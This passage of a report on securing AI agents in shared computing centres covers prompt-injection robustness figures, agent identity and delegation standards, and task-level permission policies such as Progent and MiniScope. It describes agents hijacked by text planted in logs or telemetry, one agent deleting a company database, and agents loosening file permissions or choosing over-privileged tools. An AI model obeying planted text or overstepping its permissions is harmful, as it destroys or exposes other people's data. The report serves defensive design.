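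Another attack, AIOpsDoom, manipulated telemetry, the logs and measurements that services produce. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) identifies it as a direct test on operations agents and notes that much of the other evidence comes from general tool-using agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), apparently describing the same work, reports that crafted requests led agents to compromise their own clusters. A filter based on the telemetry's known structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. Such a filter would probably be harder to build for a supercomputer, where every research program formats its errors differently.

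Recent models do better against simple attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) had models sort security alerts with and without planted text telling them an attack was harmless. In the stronger of two tests, Gemini 4 closed no case because of the text and sometimes treated the case as more suspicious. A second model, flash-lite, wrongly closed one. The paper describes such fixed phrases as a weak test.

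### Better-trained models

Developers have made their models much harder to hijack, and some observers think this may largely remove the problem. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed figures. On a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

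The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of 129 browser-agent test scenarios when Anthropic added safeguards, including a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without those safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded when the model used extended reasoning, in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The result is therefore partly evidence for checking actions, since training alone did not stop every attack.

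Anthropic's coding test is closer to operations work. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but 13 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, about 67% of the scenarios (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰), or 27, would be expected to have at least one. The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, so the average rate is too high for most scenarios and too low for the vulnerable ones. A filter on tool results reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4.

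Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. This applies better to strangers on the internet than to a colleague on the same supercomputer, who can run the same agent product under their own account and test attacks there until one works.

Low attack success rates also depend on which attack is tested. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 figures that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. By July, a newer test succeeded in 7% of coding attempts against the later Opus 4.8. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), two existing attacks on GPT-4o through a GitHub tool server succeeded about 4% of the time, while an attack designed for such servers succeeded 63% of the time. Adding training data does not reliably help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*,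 describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reasonably concludes that prevention is impossible in general, but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better.

Better training reduces the number of hijackings, but whether a low rate is good enough depends on how much damage one hijacking can do. Suppose that agents on a cluster encounter planted text 1,000 times and are hijacked 0.2% of the time, or twice on average. If narrow permissions let the agents write only to the current task's directory, the result is perhaps some lost work. If the agents have their users' full permissions, either hijacked agent could delete a group's shared data or copy out another project's.

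Resistance to planted text also does little to prevent ordinary mistakes. Opus 4.6 was among the hardest models to hijack in Shah's test, yet it deleted PocketOS's database with no attacker involved.

A computing centre usually doesn't choose which model an agent runs. Zheng and colleagues looked for several agent products on Harvard's cluster, some of which let users pick from many models. In Shah's test, the rate of word-for-word copying ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the model. An agent that opens a planted file on shared storage may be running the model most susceptible to planted instructions.

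## Giving an agent its own identity and a limited share of a person's authority

Better models will not prevent every hijacking or mistake, so a shared platform also has to limit what an agent's credentials allow. This is hard when the agent uses a person's credentials, because the platform can't apply one rule to the agent and another to the person. The usual proposal is to give the agent its own identity and have the person pass it a limited share of their authority.

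### The risks of non-human identities

Service accounts, API keys and other non-human identities caused problems long before AI agents existed. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* warns that organizations deploying agents are repeating old mistakes. It draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field, and gives no figures for how common each mistake is.

Many users give an agent their own password or token, or start it under their own account. Some organizations run several agents under one service account. In either case, the log records the actions of several parties under one name, and an investigator may be unable to tell which of them deleted a file. An administrator also can't suspend a misbehaving agent without locking out the person or stopping the other agents.

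Long-lived keys are another risk. An API key is normally a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it. People leave these keys in configuration files and logs, as the 127 exposed keys at Harvard showed, and a key that never expires is still dangerous years later.

Some agents can call tools even though the organization has not registered them and nobody is accountable for them. Surapani and colleagues call these "shadow agents" and propose a register that lists each agent's owner, permitted tools and state (registered, active, suspended or retired). The organization would keep the records of retired agents so that investigators could trace their past actions. It would also review an agent again whenever the agent gained a tool, because a new tool expands what the agent can do without any change to its code.

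Surapani and colleagues concede that a burdensome registration process would drive people to run agents in secret, so registering has to be easier than avoiding it. That requirement is hard to meet on a supercomputer, where a user can start an agent from a terminal in seconds.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

An agent that needs a credential to request its first credential has a circular problem. A password stored in its container would solve it but add another long-lived secret. Workload identity avoids both problems by having the platform verify what a program is and where it runs, then issue it a short-lived credential.

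SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. SPIRE consists of a central server and a small program on each node. (SPIRE's own name for the small program is "agent", but it contains no language model.)

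Suppose that an AI agent for diagnosing failures runs in a Kubernetes container, in the namespace `agents`, under the service account `diagnosis`. It gets its identity as follows:

1. **Registration.** An administrator tells the SPIRE server that any program with that namespace and service account should receive a certain name, made up of the site's domain and a path such as `/agents/diagnosis`.
2. **Node attestation.** Attestation means checking evidence about what a machine or program is. When a machine joins, its SPIRE program sends the server evidence about the machine, such as an identity document signed by the cloud provider. The server verifies the evidence and gives the SPIRE program its own credential.
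3. **Workload attestation.** The AI agent connects to the SPIRE program on its machine and asks for an identity, without sending a password. The SPIRE program asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which namespace and service account the process belongs to. It then looks for a matching registration.
4. **Issue.** The server signs a certificate that contains the agent's name, a public key and an expiry time. The agent also receives the matching private key.
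5. **Use.** When the agent calls another service, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the private keys. This is called mutual TLS.
6. **Rotation.** The SPIRE program obtains a new certificate before the old one expires. If the administrator deletes the registration, renewals stop and the last certificate soon becomes useless.

*Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by the software company Red Hat in which the certificates last one hour. Nobody has to copy a secret into the agent's configuration, and a certificate that leaks into a log is harmless without its private key.

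Attestation can distinguish programs only if the evidence about them differs. An agent with its own container and service account is easy to recognize, but on a supercomputer's login node, the operating system reports the same user for the agent and for the person's own commands. SPIRE can also check which program file is running, but many agents and many of the user's other scripts run under a general interpreter such as Python or Node.js.

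The evidence also doesn't include the agent's instructions or anything it has read. A hijacked agent is still the same program in the same container, so it would pass each hourly attestation.

### Credentials on Kubernetes, clouds and supercomputers

Kubernetes has a simpler form of workload identity. It can put a signed token, called a projected token, in a file in the container and replace it regularly. The token specifies the container's service account, the service that should accept the token (its audience), and when it expires. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate service account for every agent, and no token at all for containers that don't call the Kubernetes API, such as those where an agent runs code it has written.

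Cloud workload federation extends this to a cloud provider's services. An administrator configures the cloud to trust tokens from the cluster and links one service account to one cloud role. The agent usually presents its Kubernetes token and receives temporary cloud credentials for that role. The container holds no permanent cloud key, and the provider logs which workload acted. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer versions of this.

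Research clusters mostly use credentials designed for people. Kerberos, a login system common at universities and national laboratories, gives a user a ticket that works for a limited time. An SSH key identifies whoever holds the private key. CILogon lets researchers log in to shared scientific services with their university accounts.

| Credential | What it usually identifies | Usual lifetime | Effect when an agent uses it |
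|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | A running program | About an hour | Service sees the program's name, but no user |
| Kubernetes projected token | A service account | About an hour | Same, within the cluster |
| Federated cloud credential | A cloud role | Hours at most | Same, in the cloud provider's log |
| Kerberos ticket | A person | Several hours to a day | Service sees the person |
| SSH key | A person's account | No expiry unless the site sets one | Service sees the person |
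| CILogon login | A person, through their university | Varies | Service sees the person |

Neither group is enough for an agent that acts on a user's behalf. A SPIFFE certificate identifies the diagnosis agent but not the user who asked for the diagnosis, while a Kerberos ticket identifies the user but not the agent. Shorter lifetimes don't solve this, because an agent with a user's ten-hour ticket can still do anything the user can until the ticket expires.

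### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. It is an internet standard that extends OAuth, the common system for giving a program limited access to a person's account without sharing the person's password.

With impersonation, the credential identifies only the person, so the service receiving the request cannot distinguish the agent from its user, although the credential may still be narrow in scope or short-lived. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the credential identifies both parties. The service can therefore limit the agent separately and record whether the person or the agent took each action.

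An agent that runs under its user's account impersonates the user in this sense, as does a program that receives a forwarded Kerberos ticket. Purdue RCAC holds users responsible for everything an agent does under their account, a rule that fits this arrangement well. Delegation can preserve that responsibility because the record still names the user. It also lets the centre see that an agent acted and block the agent without blocking the user.

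Kubernetes lets an account with the right permission add impersonation headers to a request, naming the user it is acting for. Podala Narasimha suggests that agents use these headers because Kubernetes then applies the user's permissions and records both identities in its audit log. But Kubernetes applies only the user's permissions, so giving the agent a narrow role does not limit what the impersonated request can do.

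This may also undermine another of Podala Narasimha's safeguards, an admission rule that stops agents from deleting services. The rule identifies agents by their service account name, but Kubernetes replaces that name with the user's before it runs admission control. An administrator who wanted both safeguards would have to rewrite the rule.

### A token exchange

Suppose that the user in the earlier example, who belongs to projects A and B, is named Alice. She asks the diagnosis agent why a job in project A failed. The site has an authorization server, which issues tokens, and a gateway that accepts them. Under RFC 8693, the exchange goes roughly like this:

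1. Alice logs in and receives a token that names her. It may also contain a `may_act` field, which lists the agent as someone allowed to act for her.
2. The agent obtains a token that names the agent, for example by using its workload identity.
3. The agent, or a program in front of it, sends both to the authorization server, with Alice's as the subject token and the agent's as the actor token. It also states where it will use the new token and what scope, or set of permissions, it wants.
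4. The server validates both tokens, checks whether its rules permit the delegation, and issues a new token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the gateway, which checks the signature, audience and expiry time before it considers the request.

The new token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "site-login-service",
  "aud": "cluster-gateway",
  "exp": 1790000900,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "project-a:read project-a:submit",
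  "act": { "sub": "diagnosis-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields are the issuer, the audience and the expiry time, which is given in seconds since the start of 1970. The subject field, `sub`, names the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor field, `act`, names the agent. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the agent cannot change the scope or substitute another user.

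The actor token is optional in the standard. If the agent sends only Alice's token, the result is impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the server decides whether to name both parties in the token it issues, so a site can use token exchange without having delegation.

An overly broad request can also give an agent permissions it doesn't need. Jones and colleagues explain that a token with several scopes and several target services carries every scope at every service. For example, if an agent needs to write to project A's file service and read from project B's, but requests one token with the scopes "read" and "write" for both, it is also requesting permission to read from A and write to B. Requesting a separate token for each service would avoid this.

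Implementations don't yet agree on which token fields should identify the agent and the user. In Red Hat's demonstration, a program placed in front of the agent exchanges the user's token, so the agent's code doesn't have to. But the resulting token names the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of RFC 8693. A service that followed the standard would treat the user as acting for the agent and might check the wrong party's permissions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing specifications don't represent these relationships consistently across token types.

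### The intersection of two sets of permissions

A token that names two parties is only useful if the service has a rule for combining their permissions. Podala Narasimha and Red Hat both use the intersection, meaning that the agent may do something only if the user may do it and the agent may do it too. If *U* is the set of the user's permissions and *C* is the agent's ceiling, the most it may ever do for anyone, then the effective authority is:

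*E* = *U* ∩ *C*

RFC 8693 doesn't impose this rule. It supplies the two names, and the authorization server or the service has to apply the intersection.

The table lists five possible permissions on the cluster. Alice belongs to projects A and B, but for simplicity the table includes only one of her permissions in B. The diagnosis agent serves everyone, so its ceiling includes read access in all three projects, but it may not write files.

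| Permission | Alice (*U*) | Agent's ceiling (*C*) | Agent acting for Alice (*U* ∩ *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write files in A | Yes | No | No |
| Submit jobs to A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read files in B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read files in C | No | Yes | No |

The agent can't delete Alice's files in project A, because its ceiling excludes writing. It also can't read project C for her, although it can for a member of C. If Bob belongs only to project A, the agent can read A and submit jobs there for him, but it can't tell him what is in B. These limits remove the confused-deputy problem that a shared operations agent otherwise creates.

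Red Hat's demonstration applies the same rule to documents. Alice may read engineering and finance documents. An agent named `reviewer-ops` may handle engineering and administration, so it can read only engineering documents for her. An agent named `summarizer-hr` can read none for her. Agents get no permissions from their names, and a new agent has no access until an administrator lists its permissions.

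The intersection still lets the diagnosis agent read project B for Alice, which her request doesn't require. The token's scope can add a third set, such as *S* = {read A, submit A}, so that the effective authority *U* ∩ *C* ∩ *S* excludes project B. But a person or program has to work out the right scope for each task, because the two identities don't contain that information.

### A second agent

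Agents often pass part of a task to other agents. Suppose the diagnosis agent asks a repair agent, whose ceiling is {read A, write A}, to examine the job script. The question is whether the diagnosis agent's limits still apply.

If the system combines only Alice's permissions with the repair agent's, the result is {read A, write A}. The diagnosis agent could not write to A itself, but now it can have the repair agent do so. Anyone who hijacks the diagnosis agent gets the same ability. If the system also keeps the diagnosis agent's ceiling, the result is {read A}:

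{read A, write A, submit A, read B} ∩ {read A, submit A, read B, read C} ∩ {read A, write A} = {read A}

Each further agent adds another set of permissions to the intersection, so the effective authority can never grow. Surapani and colleagues call the usual failure "authority drift", in which an action at the end of a chain has broader permission than the person originally granted, or its origin is less clear.

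RFC 8693 can record the delegation chain but doesn't enforce the reduction in authority at each step. A token for the repair agent would name the repair agent in `act`, with the diagnosis agent nested inside it. The standard requires services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. A service that follows it would therefore ignore the diagnosis agent's ceiling, so the authorization server has to remove "write A" from the scope when it issues the second token. According to an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, token exchange also doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path through successive exchanges. The draft proposes six formats for doing so.

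Macaroons, an older kind of token that Surapani and colleagues discuss, let a holder add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted service, before passing the token on. The holder cannot remove existing restrictions. The restrictions work only if the service that finally receives the macaroon can interpret them.

Strictly shrinking permissions at each delegation can block work that the person wants done. Alice may want the repair agent to correct the script, but the diagnosis agent can't pass on write permission that it doesn't have. The repair agent could get its own delegation from Alice, which keeps the diagnosis agent's permissions narrow but may require another decision from her. This is safer than giving the coordinating agent every permission that any of its helpers might need, which would make the coordinator the most valuable agent to hijack.

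### Sessions that outlast tokens, shared processes and theft

A short-lived token limits an action only if something checks the token. Services often check it when a connection opens, then leave the connection open after the token expires. Batch jobs make the problem worse. An agent might submit a job with a token that expires in 15 minutes, and the job might start the next morning and run for a day. The scheduler runs the job with all of Alice's file permissions unless the site has built a way to apply the token's limits to the job.

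A new token can also outlive the tokens used to obtain it. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old and new tokens. In their delegation example, the user's token has 50 seconds left and the new token lasts an hour. Cancelling the user's token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, so a site has to arrange that separately. Ending the new token when the old one ends would be safer, but it would interrupt an agent monitoring a three-day simulation while its user is asleep.

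Sub-agents are hard to separate when they share one process. SPIRE identifies a running program, so a planner, a log reader and a code writer in the same program share its certificate, and each may be able to read tokens meant for the others. In Red Hat's main set-up, the certificate belongs to the service that handles requests, and the agent's name appears only in the token, so the service has to keep the agents apart internally. Sub-agents need separate processes or containers if their permissions must differ and stay separate even when one is hijacked.

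Short token lifetimes also give only limited protection against theft, because a stolen token can do damage before it expires. At the median rate Zheng and colleagues measured at Harvard, an agent issues about 210 commands in an hour, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. NIST recommends proof of possession, where the sender signs each request with a private key, so someone who finds only the token in a log can't use it.

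Red Hat makes a similar argument for combining certificates with tokens, since a thief with a stolen token still can't open a connection that requires the certificate. This protects against a thief elsewhere on the network, but not against an attacker who controls the agent's process and can use the token, the certificate and the private key together. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who hijacks the agent through planted text, since that attacker doesn't need to steal any credentials.

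On a supercomputer, the gateway may be able to read a token that names Alice, the agent and project A, but the filesystem checks only user and group numbers. If the gateway starts a command under Alice's account, the command gets all of Alice's file permissions, regardless of the token's limits. Red Hat says its demonstration does not solve the problem of translating a delegation token into the credentials that each resource accepts. Sweeney (2026) raised a related problem in an IETF discussion, asking for guidance on chains in which some steps use API keys or session tokens instead of OAuth.

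### Valid identities and unwanted actions

The most important limit is that a verified identity shows who is acting, not whether the action serves the task. If text planted in project A's log gets Alice's agent to copy files from project B, every identity check still passes, because the certificate is genuine, the token correctly names Alice and the agent, and both are allowed to read B. The agent's scope could exclude project B, but the agent could still waste A's allocation on useless jobs, because its scope includes submitting jobs to A.

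The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) requires a cryptographic signature on each message from a user, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. Planted text may be written as if it came from the agent's owner, but that doesn't change whose permissions the gateway applies.

Kodathala compared three designs on nine cases from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat and shell access. A gateway that verifies the user's identity and applies rules to the arguments of each call blocked all nine. A design with rules but no user verification blocked four. A design that used delegation tokens, without rules on individual calls, blocked none.

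The comparison is small, and Kodathala developed the winning design, so the exact scores don't mean much. The pattern is still plausible, because identity and rules on actions address different failures, and a delegation token alone leaves the agent free to misuse whatever the token permits. Kodathala also acknowledges that verified identity helps most when an attacker other than the current user tries to borrow someone else's authority. It doesn't stop an injection that uses the current user's authority, as the text in Alice's log does.

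More detailed tokens could narrow the gap. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, how many calls it needs or when it is finished. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry such details in a structured form, but a task policy has to derive them from a request such as "find out why my job failed".

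### Standards for agent identity

Most of the technical parts already exist. Standards bodies are trying to agree on how to combine them for agents, and much of this work is still in draft.

The IETF's main effort is in WIMSE, a working group on workload identity. According to the record for the IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, known as AIMS. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on a text, not that it has approved a standard. The July 2026 version of the original draft sets out a framework for using existing standards and identifying gaps, rather than defining a new protocol. Minutes from the group's June meeting refer to the OAuth documents as a "maze" and record proposals to use SPIFFE-style names, avoid static shared credentials and rely on OAuth for delegation.

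According to the minutes of a June meeting of the IETF group responsible for OAuth, one participant counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. The participant used Claude to find and evaluate the drafts because there was too much for one person to read. Anyone can submit a draft, so the number shows interest but not agreement.

Updated charter text for the IETF OAuth group mentions automated agents that act for users and organizations. Work on the underlying workload identities is further along. By July, an IETF document on workload identity practices had reached an area director for review, one of the later steps before publication.

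Delegation between organizations is less settled. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing mechanisms assume one trusted domain and a few steps of delegation. A researcher's agent could break both assumptions by using a university login, a national supercomputer and a commercial model provider in one task.

The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth. It also produced AuthZEN, which NIST describes as a standard way to communicate with external policy decision and enforcement points. The threats subgroup of its AI identity community group submitted the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* in March 2026. The response offers advice to NIST and is not a specification that a computing centre could adopt.

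NIST's own project is at an early stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, who propose a demonstration with commercially available products, followed by a practice guide. Besides SPIFFE and OAuth, they are considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, a NIST-backed model for detailed access rules. The initial work would cover agents inside an organization but not outside agents from untrusted sources.

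The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a NIST talk, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* had a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but it still described the demonstration as a potential project and invited feedback. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".)

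Booth and colleagues also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need to take. With SPIFFE and token exchange, the platform can reliably attach permissions to a particular agent and user, but somebody must first decide what those permissions should be and write them down.

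## Writing permissions for a single task

Administrators usually write permissions for a role, working out what a "diagnosis agent" might need and giving every diagnosis agent the same list. This suits a backup program, which does the same thing every night. But an agent's next step depends on what it has just read, so the administrator has to anticipate every failure somebody might ask about and permit whatever diagnosing it could require. The resulting role can read every project's files, query every queue and submit jobs, although answering Alice's question about one failed job requires very little of that access.

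An agent with a wide role can't be relied on to choose the narrowest tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Christodorescu and colleagues give an example of permissions that fit a task. A user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems. The only access the agent needs on the site is to open the issue's page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its write access. No role could contain either rule, because the issue number first appears in the request.

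The follow-up request is also harder to handle safely. The system can clear the agent's history before working out the new permissions, but this throws away useful work. It can also keep the history, which by then includes text that strangers wrote on the page.

### Five levels of least privilege

A system can narrow an agent's permissions at five levels. For Alice's failed job in project A, they might look like this:

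| Level | What the system limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has at all | No tool for deleting files |
| Invocation | Whether the agent may use a tool at this step | No test job until the agent has read the log |
| Argument | The values in a call | Only job 48213, only project A |
| Data | How much information a call passes on | The last 500 lines of the log, without any keys |
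| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A log reader gets the log but no scheduler tools |

Removing a tool is simple and works well against planted text, since the agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. But many agents on clusters have a shell, which can do nearly everything the account can. The coding toolkit in *Authority Is Not a String* has four tools, one of which runs shell commands, so removing the other three would hardly limit the agent.

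On a cluster, the arguments of a tool call matter more than which tools the agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but, by default, don't check each call's arguments before allowing it. An agent with a file-reading tool can then read any file that the account it runs under can read.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that rewrites tool calls to remove sensitive data they don't need. Its test covered 90 scenarios, but the four "models" were simulated profiles that altered prepared tool calls in fixed ways, so the test is weak evidence about real agents.

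*Authority Is Not a String* sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task. When the main agent proposes how much authority to give a sub-agent, the software keeps the grant within that ceiling. A hijacked main agent could still give its sub-agents more authority than they need, but only up to the ceiling.

Permissions also need to expire. *CreepScope* (2026) separates whether each call is authorized from whether permissions disappear after use. A system could grant a permission as a lease that covers only one step. If Alice's agent needs to submit one test job early on, its permission to submit jobs would expire before it opens the next file.

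### A task policy for Alice's job

A task policy puts these limits into rules that software can check. The policy below uses a simplified version of the rule format from Progent, a system for controlling agents' tool calls (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025).

```
forbid read_file    when path matches "*.key"
allow  read_file    when path matches "/projects/a/runs/48213/*"
allow  job_details  when job_id == 48213
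allow  submit_job   when project == "a"
                     and script == "/projects/a/runs/48213/job.sh"
                     and nodes == 1 and minutes <= 10
```

Each rule names an effect, a tool and conditions on the tool's arguments. If no rule allows a call, the system refuses it. The agent can read the failed run's files, look up the job and run the same script again for ten minutes on one node. It can't read project B, as long as the checker resolves each path to its real location before comparing it with the rule.

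The condition on `script` is easy to forget. A job runs with all of Alice's file permissions, so an agent allowed to submit any script could submit one that copies project B. The condition prevents this as long as nobody changes `job.sh`, but it also stops the agent from testing a corrected script.

Now suppose the log ends with "cannot read /projects/b/mesh/wing.h5: unexpected end of file". Alice had reused a geometry file from project B, and someone's interrupted copy had truncated it. The agent has to look at the file in B to confirm this, but the policy denies access. This is a false denial, the refusal of an action that the task legitimately needed.

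Whoever wrote the policy could hardly have foreseen that step, since Alice asked only about a job in project A. Allowing the agent to read any file mentioned in the log would fix the problem, but a colleague who wanted the contents of project B could then plant a log message that mentions a file there. A legitimate call and a hijacked one can be identical, so the policy check needs more than the call's arguments to determine whether to allow it.

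A narrower permission would help here, because the agent could confirm the fault from the file's size and modification date without reading its contents.

### Four sources of a task policy

**A person** could write the rules. Alice knows which files her job uses, but she would probably spend longer on the rules than on the diagnosis. The centre's administrators know the rule language but not her job. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's security guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. People already write rules for agents in instruction files, as Crane did at PocketOS, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control to enforce them.

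A computing centre could write a policy template for "diagnose a failed job" and fill in the project and job number from the scheduler's records. An expert would review the template once, and the centre could reuse it for thousands of requests. The template would not fit unusual requests, though, and if the centre widened it after every complaint, it would gradually become as broad as a role.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining a permission ceiling for each role, a classifier that identifies the kind of task, and rules that prohibit certain combinations of permissions. Such rules matter for Alice because she ordinarily reads from project B and writes to A's shared directory, but an agent that does both can expose B's data to everyone in A.

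**A model can write the policy from the request.** This takes no effort from Alice and can produce a different policy for every task. The model can also make mistakes that nobody notices until the policy blocks an action the task needs or the agent does damage the policy should have prevented.

**Past runs.** *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, where a temporary agent handles each task and receives only the personal data the task requires. The system adjusts its data-sharing rules based on the results of earlier tasks, balancing task success against privacy.

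Rules learned from past runs could save work on a cluster, where many diagnoses are similar. But those runs show what agents did, which isn't always what they needed to do. Some of the agents at Harvard ran `chmod 777` when they got a permission error, and a policy learned from successful runs there might well permit it. The record would also lack rare but legitimate steps.

### Progent

Progent takes its task policies from a model but leaves the decision on each call to ordinary software. It works in a loop:

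1. A policy model reads the list of tools and the user's request, and writes the first policy. It has not yet received any file or tool result, so text planted there can't influence the draft.
2. When the agent makes a tool call, the software applies the "forbid" rules for that tool, then the "allow" rules, and refuses anything that no rule allows. A refusal can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. The default is the error message.
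3. After the call, the policy model decides whether the policy might need an update. For this decision it receives the request and the call but not the result.
4. If it decides that an update might be needed, it reads the result as well and writes a new policy.
5. A solver compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing extra, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

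Step 4 exposes the policy model to untrusted text, so step 5 has to catch the consequences. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and an expansion otherwise. The sets can be enormous, because a path or a number has many possible values, so the software can't compare them one call at a time. Instead it turns both policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. For each tool, the solver in effect looks for arguments that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If there are none, the update is a narrowing.

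Suppose Alice's policy allows test jobs on one node for up to ten minutes. An update that lowers the limit to five minutes narrows the policy. An update to two nodes and five minutes keeps the same total of node-minutes, but it allows two-node jobs, which the old policy would have refused. The solver finds such a job and classes the update as an expansion. It does the same for an update that removes one permission and adds another.

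Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. This holds even if planted text completely controls the policy model, because the solver doesn't read the text. Monotonic confinement doesn't guarantee that the first policy was right or that the person approving an expansion decides well.

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy model.

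| Arrangement | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues report that on both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

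Models that already resisted attacks well also benefited. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, and with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained against prompt injection, it fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. The choice of policy model mattered somewhat more, but attack success stayed below 5% with every policy model Shi and colleagues tried.

The 1.0% is not evidence for the solver, which blocked nothing because the system approved every expansion in that arrangement. The improvement came from the policy model writing sensible rules and mostly ignoring planted text. Shi and colleagues chose automatic approval to represent a careless user. They also planted text telling the policy model to permit the attacker's tools, which raised attack success only slightly. The solver helped when the system refused all expansions, which gave the lowest attack rate of the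 automatic arrangements. The 0% for human review depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never, for example, approve payments to an unrestricted list of recipients.

The AgentDojo test also provides little evidence about the attack that most concerns Alice. Shi and colleagues let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, since agents need them to gather information. On a shared cluster, an unwanted read from project B is itself the harm. Progent applies such general rules before the task policy, which cannot override them. If a centre allowed all reads by a general rule, Alice's task policy could not block reads from B.

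### MiniScope and AgenTRIM

Progent uses a model to determine which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates them, for agents that use online services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent submits a list of the calls it plans to make. MiniScope then finds the OAuth scopes that cover those calls and prompts the user to grant any that are missing. The user can grant them once, for the session, or permanently.

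The calculation is necessary because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 calls. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost based on the number of calls it permits, and solves

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if it chooses the scope and 0 if it doesn't, on the condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan.

The solver does not always choose the narrowest set of permissions. Suppose a task needs nine calls, and two scopes cover exactly those nine by permitting six each, with three in common. If each scope's score is the number of calls it permits and the solver minimizes the total, the pair scores 12. A single scope that permits the nine calls and one more scores 10, so the solver would choose it and grant an unnecessary permission. Zhu and colleagues also allow other ways of scoring scopes.

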